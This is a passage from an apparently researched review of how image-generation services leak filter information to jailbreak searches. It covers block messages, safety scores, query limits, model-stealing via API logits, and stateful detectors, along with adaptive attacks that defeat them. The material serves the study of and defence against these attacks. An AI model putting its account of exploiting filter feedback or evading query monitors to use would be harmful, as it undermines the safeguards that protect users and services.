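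The detectors' results also differ from one another. When Li and colleagues generated four pictures per prompt with GPT-image-2, MHSC flagged at least one as unsafe for five of SneakyPrompt's 45 targets, while Q16 did so for 15. When Yang and colleagues rechecked some of MIND's results with a second detector, MIND's success rate fell from 100% to 84% against an image classifier but rose from 80% to 86% against a text classifier.

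A search that uses a detector to decide when to stop makes false alarms more common. Suppose a detector wrongly reports a cat in 2% of pictures without one. If a search makes 50 such pictures and the errors are independent, it has a 64% chance of at least one false success:

$$1-0.98^{50}\approx 0.64.$$

Human checks can catch these errors, but Yang and colleagues describe theirs only briefly. Two annotators examined 100 random samples and agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) above 0.82. Yang and colleagues call the annotators' agreement with the automatic judges "high" but give no figure, and they don't say whether the samples included pictures from rival attacks or failed searches. Labelling failed attempts from both the full and the binary versions of MIND would test the claim of collapse much more directly.

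## What a service gains and loses by revealing less

If detailed replies help a search, a service can try to slow the search by revealing less. Kaneko and Baldwin suggest that developers measure how much information each reply leaks and use this to decide what to disclose and how many queries to allow. An image service has less control over what it reveals because searchers can score any picture they receive, whatever message comes with it. In OpenAI's tests of Images 2.5, only 21.9% of the adversarial requests ended in a block, so changing the block message would have affected about one reply in five.

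### What services return for a blocked request

As of September 2026, OpenAI's image API (the interface for other programs) can give developers more detail about a block than MIND tries to infer. According to OpenAI's developer guide, *Image generation*, an error may include whether the input or the output triggered the block and broad categories such as "violence", but not the filter's internal labels or scores. OpenAI advises developers to show their own users a generic message and keep the details for logs and support.

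Earlier messages contained less detail. A developer's forum post, *Gpt-image-1 Moderation Blocks Prompts Allowed by DALL·E 3 (Pop Culture References)*, quotes one that mentions only a rejection by the safety system.

Google documents three responses for its Gemini image models, depending on whether the model refuses in words, a filter blocks the prompt, or a filter blocks the picture. Some blocks also include a code for the type of harm and whether it was in the prompt or the picture.

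Google's older Imagen models could also return safety scores, but these were off by default, according to Google's *Configure Responsible AI safety settings*. *Responsible AI and usage guidelines for Imagen* describes scores rounded to one decimal place for prompts and pictures that passed. Blocked pictures had no scores, and Google never disclosed the scores from some of its sensitive filters. Google has since deprecated Imagen, and *Migrate from Imagen to a Gemini Image model ("Nano Banana")* gives August 17, 2026 as the earliest shutdown date.

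| Service | Stage of the block | Category | Score for a blocked picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API | Sometimes | Sometimes, in broad terms | No |
| Google's Gemini image models | Yes | Sometimes, as a code | None documented |
| Google's Imagen, now deprecated | Yes | As a code | No |

### One message for every kind of block

A service could return the same notice for a refused prompt and a withheld picture. This would hide which filter acted, which is at most one bit of information per block. In OpenAI's tests, 89.1% of sexual prompts and 16.3% of violent prompts ended in a block, so a uniform notice could hide at most 0.89 bits per query for sexual prompts and 0.16 for violent ones.

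If a service didn't reveal which stage blocked a request, the searcher would still see whether a picture came back. The delay could also reveal the stage, because an image filter can't act until the generator has produced an image. To hide the stage, the service would also have to make the waiting times similar.

MIND's ablation gives a rough idea of how much this could slow a search, since binary signals added about nine queries per target. A uniform message would probably have a smaller effect, because the binary version also gave up scores that MIND calculates from returned pictures, and a service can't take those scores away. Nine extra queries would also cost only about five cents to $1.90, based on OpenAI's listed prices of $0.006 to $0.211 for a square picture from GPT Image 2, depending on quality.

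The service would have to return fewer pictures to hide more. The cat-and-dog service could refuse a request for a cat instead of drawing an empty sofa. A refusal would leave the searcher no picture to measure, but it would confirm that the service had blocked something. Honest users whose prompts came too close to breaking the rule would also get no picture.

### Labels and scores

Category labels are probably more useful to honest users than to attackers. An attacker trying to get a cat past the filter already knows why the filter blocked the prompt, but a user who asked for a leopard-print cushion does not, and the label "animals" would explain the refusal. An attacker learns more from a label when a prompt could break several rules at once.

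Scores would help an attacker much more. If the service returned the filter's estimates for the four blocked candidates in the earlier example (0.97, 0.90, 0.71 and 0.52), the search could pick out D immediately. Rounding them to one decimal place would give 1.0, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, which would keep the candidates in the right order and hide only small differences, such as those a zeroth-order method tries to measure. Withholding the scores of blocked requests, as Google withheld Imagen's pictures, therefore protects a filter better than rounding them.

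If a service withholds scores, a searcher can still estimate them. JailFuzzer does this from past replies, and other attacks use surrogate filters. These estimates may be poor, but the service can't stop a searcher from making them.

### How much restricted replies cost one attack

An attack on language models provides a direct measure of how much restricted replies hinder an attacker. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the final layer of several OpenAI models through the public API. This layer produces a logit for every token in the vocabulary, and the attack depended on finding those logits.

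The API had two features that made this easy. It returned the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens, and it let customers add a bias to any token's logit. The attacker could use the bias to push four tokens into the top five, next to a reference token. If $y_i$ and $y_R$ are the log-probabilities of a promoted token and the reference, and $B$ is the bias, the difference between their logits is

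$$z_i-z_R=y_i-y_R-B.$$

Each query therefore gave four logits. Without log-probabilities, the attacker could see only which token ranked first, but could still use an interval search to adjust a token's bias until that token just ranked first. Binary search for a classifier's decision boundary uses the same idea.

| What the API returns | Queries per logit | Bits of precision |
|---|---|---|
| Top five log-probabilities | 0.25 | 23.0 |
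| Top log-probability only, with the bias limited to two values | 1.0 | 6.1 |
| No log-probabilities, simple interval search | 10.0 | 7.2 |
| No log-probabilities, best attack | 3.7 | 18.0 |

With the log-probabilities hidden, the best attack still worked, but it needed about 15 times as many queries and recovered the logits less precisely. Whether that increase is a real obstacle can depend on the target. Extracting the layer from the smallest model had cost about $4, so 15 times as much would still be only $60. For one version of GPT-3.5, Carlini and colleagues estimated a cost of $2,000, which would become about $30,000.

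The factor of 15 doesn't apply to image prompts. Carlini and colleagues were measuring exact numbers and could adjust the bias in fine steps, while a written prompt has no such control. Removing the bias setting would have prevented their attack, but other customers use it to constrain what a model writes. OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs after learning of the attack.

### Limits on queries

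A query limit reduces how many replies a search can learn from, though each reply still reveals as much as before. The table estimates the effect of such a limit. The first two columns assume a constant chance of success per query, 7.4% and 3.6%, as estimated earlier from MIND's ablation. The last column gives the measured results of Reason2Attack's trained model.

| Queries allowed per target | Full MIND | Binary signals | Reason2Attack |
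|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 4% | About 60% |
| 6 | 37% | 20% | 90% |
| 20 | 79% | 52% | Not tested |
| 50 | 98% | 84% | Not tested |

The attacks ran on different systems, so the columns don't show which attack is stronger. They do show that a strict query limit would reduce MIND's success more than coarser replies would. Allowing six queries instead of 50 lowers full MIND's success by about 61 points, and switching to binary signals lowers it by 14. The same limit has no effect on an attack that usually succeeds on its first few guesses.

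A real service can't limit queries per target because it doesn't know the searcher's target. It has to limit them per account, and a searcher may have several accounts. OpenAI may require organisations to verify their identity before they use its image models, which makes extra accounts harder to get. Carlini and colleagues point out that stopping someone from spreading queries over many accounts requires pooling all users' records, which creates serious privacy risks.

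Account limits also affect large customers. In the forum thread *Worried about being banned*, one user reported creating about 50 images every five minutes and sometimes spending $1,000 a day. That is far more than any of these searches needs for one target, so a limit low enough to stop a search could make the service useless to such a customer.

### Detecting a search from its queries

A service can look for accounts whose queries resemble a search instead of limiting everyone. The idea comes from work on image classifiers, where an attacker makes thousands of slightly altered copies of a picture. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, stored each user's past queries and flagged a new query as part of an attack if its average distance to its nearest neighbours was too small. They measured success by how many accounts an attacker would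 lose before producing a picture that fooled the classifier.

They also suggested banning the account after a random number of further queries instead of immediately. An immediate ban is itself feedback, because it shows the attacker which query led to detection.

*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) replaced the distances with fingerprints, short codes that are nearly the same for similar pictures. Comparing fingerprints was fast enough to check each query against those from every account, so changing accounts no longer helped attackers. Blacklight detected most of the attacks after two to six queries, although they normally needed thousands. When it rejected every query it detected, the attacks' success rate fell to 0%, compared with 78% to 100% under the earlier detector.

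Those results did not hold against attacks that adapt to the detector. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) found that, for each of four defences, including Blacklight, at least one such attack succeeded 99% of the time. According to *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024), comparing queries one pair at a time is a weak defence because an adaptive attacker can keep each pair just different enough to avoid detection, while harmless queries are sometimes similar by chance.

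A more recent detector also uses the order of the queries. In *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) noticed that an attacker chooses each query in response to earlier replies, so the classifier's scores follow a pattern over time. Frames from a security camera may look just as similar, but they don't depend on the replies. Their detector found up to 100% of the attacks with a false-positive rate of at most 6%, compared with the 42% they report for an earlier method.

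Even a 6% false-alarm rate is high when attacks are rare. If one customer in 1,000 is running an attack and the detector flags 6% of the honest customers, it flags about 60 of them for every attacker. Chen, Carlini and Wagner set their threshold to flag only 0.1% of ordinary pictures. At OpenAI's volume of 4 billion images a week, with one image per request, that rate would still produce 4 million false alarms a week.

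All three of these detectors were built for classifiers, and prompt searches are harder to detect. An attack on a classifier has to end with a picture close to the original, so some of its queries must be similar, but a prompt search can change nearly all the words. Honest users also reword a request many times until they like the picture, so a run of similar prompts is normal. The search may also be short, since MIND averages 14 queries and Reason2Attack fewer than three.

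A service could look for jailbreak searches by comparing the meanings of a user's prompts instead of their wording, because a searcher has to keep asking for much the same picture to match the target. An honest user refining one idea would look similar, though, so the service would also need to consider how many of the user's requests its filters had blocked.

Evidence from image generators is limited. *When Memory Becomes a Vulnerability* (2025) tested defences against an attack that spreads a request over several turns of a conversation. The most effective defence brought a modest gain, reducing the success rate by 7.4% on one set of prompts and making the attack use more queries. It worked by checking the content of the conversation rather than by detecting that a search was under way.

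Revealing less or monitoring queries does little against prompts that the attacker has prepared offline. Chen, Carlini and Wagner acknowledge that their method can't detect attacks that make no queries. Hiding the reasons for a filter's other decisions also doesn't stop it from accepting a wording that it should have blocked.

### What honest users and auditors lose

Developers' complaints show what unexplained refusals are like for users, but not how common they are. One user in *Worried about being banned* reported that a request for a cross-stitch giraffe always triggered a policy warning. The large customer in the same thread had trouble with a request for a floating cat and worried about being suspended. When a service punishes repeated violations without explaining them, honest users can't tell what to stop doing.

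A reason code can help developers work out why a filter blocked a harmless prompt. In *Imagen 3 filter sensitivity*, a developer asked for a close-up of "John Smith" in a sharp suit and received only an error and a code. Google's table lists that code as "Celebrity", so the filter may have mistaken an ordinary name for a famous person's. Without the code, the developer could have spent a long time guessing at the cause.

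Incomplete information can also confuse people. Apoorv Circus (2024), in *DALL-E 3 Error*, posted an error from Microsoft's Azure service, which had refused a request for a picture of two cartoon characters. The error included only one filter result, a jailbreak check that had found nothing, so the user still didn't know why the request was refused.

Appeals are harder without a reason because the user has nothing specific to dispute. A service can reduce this problem by keeping the full record privately and giving the user a reference number, but this helps only if someone at the company reviews the record. One of OpenAI's error messages, quoted in the forum thread *API Issue*, includes such a number for reporting mistakes, but the developer did not expect anyone to act on a report.

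Outside researchers lose information too. Sheng and colleagues could record GPT-image-2's safety response only as blocked or not blocked, so their low success rates don't show which safeguard worked. If a service sanitises a picture without saying so, an auditor may count the result as a bypass, which makes the filters look weaker than they are. The auditor may also miss that the service is altering harmless requests.

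### Full signals for the developer's own testers

A developer can hide the scores from the public and still give them to its own red team, so that the testers find more weaknesses with the same number of queries. In the TCBS-Attack experiments, a search without feedback from either filter succeeded on fewer than half as many targets as the full method.

Testing only from the outside can also give false confidence. If a search fails, the filter may be strong, or the search may have been stuck on a plateau. The filter's scores would show how close the prompts came to passing. Records of each stage would show whether a second filter caught what the first one missed, or whether the generator failed to draw the subject.

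The developer can then repeat the test with the same search and query budget, but with only the replies that a customer would see. The difference between the two success rates would measure how much hiding the scores protects against that search. If the difference is small, the developer could give users better explanations at little risk. If it is large, the filter depends on attackers not learning its scores, and the developer should strengthen it before attackers find another way to estimate them.
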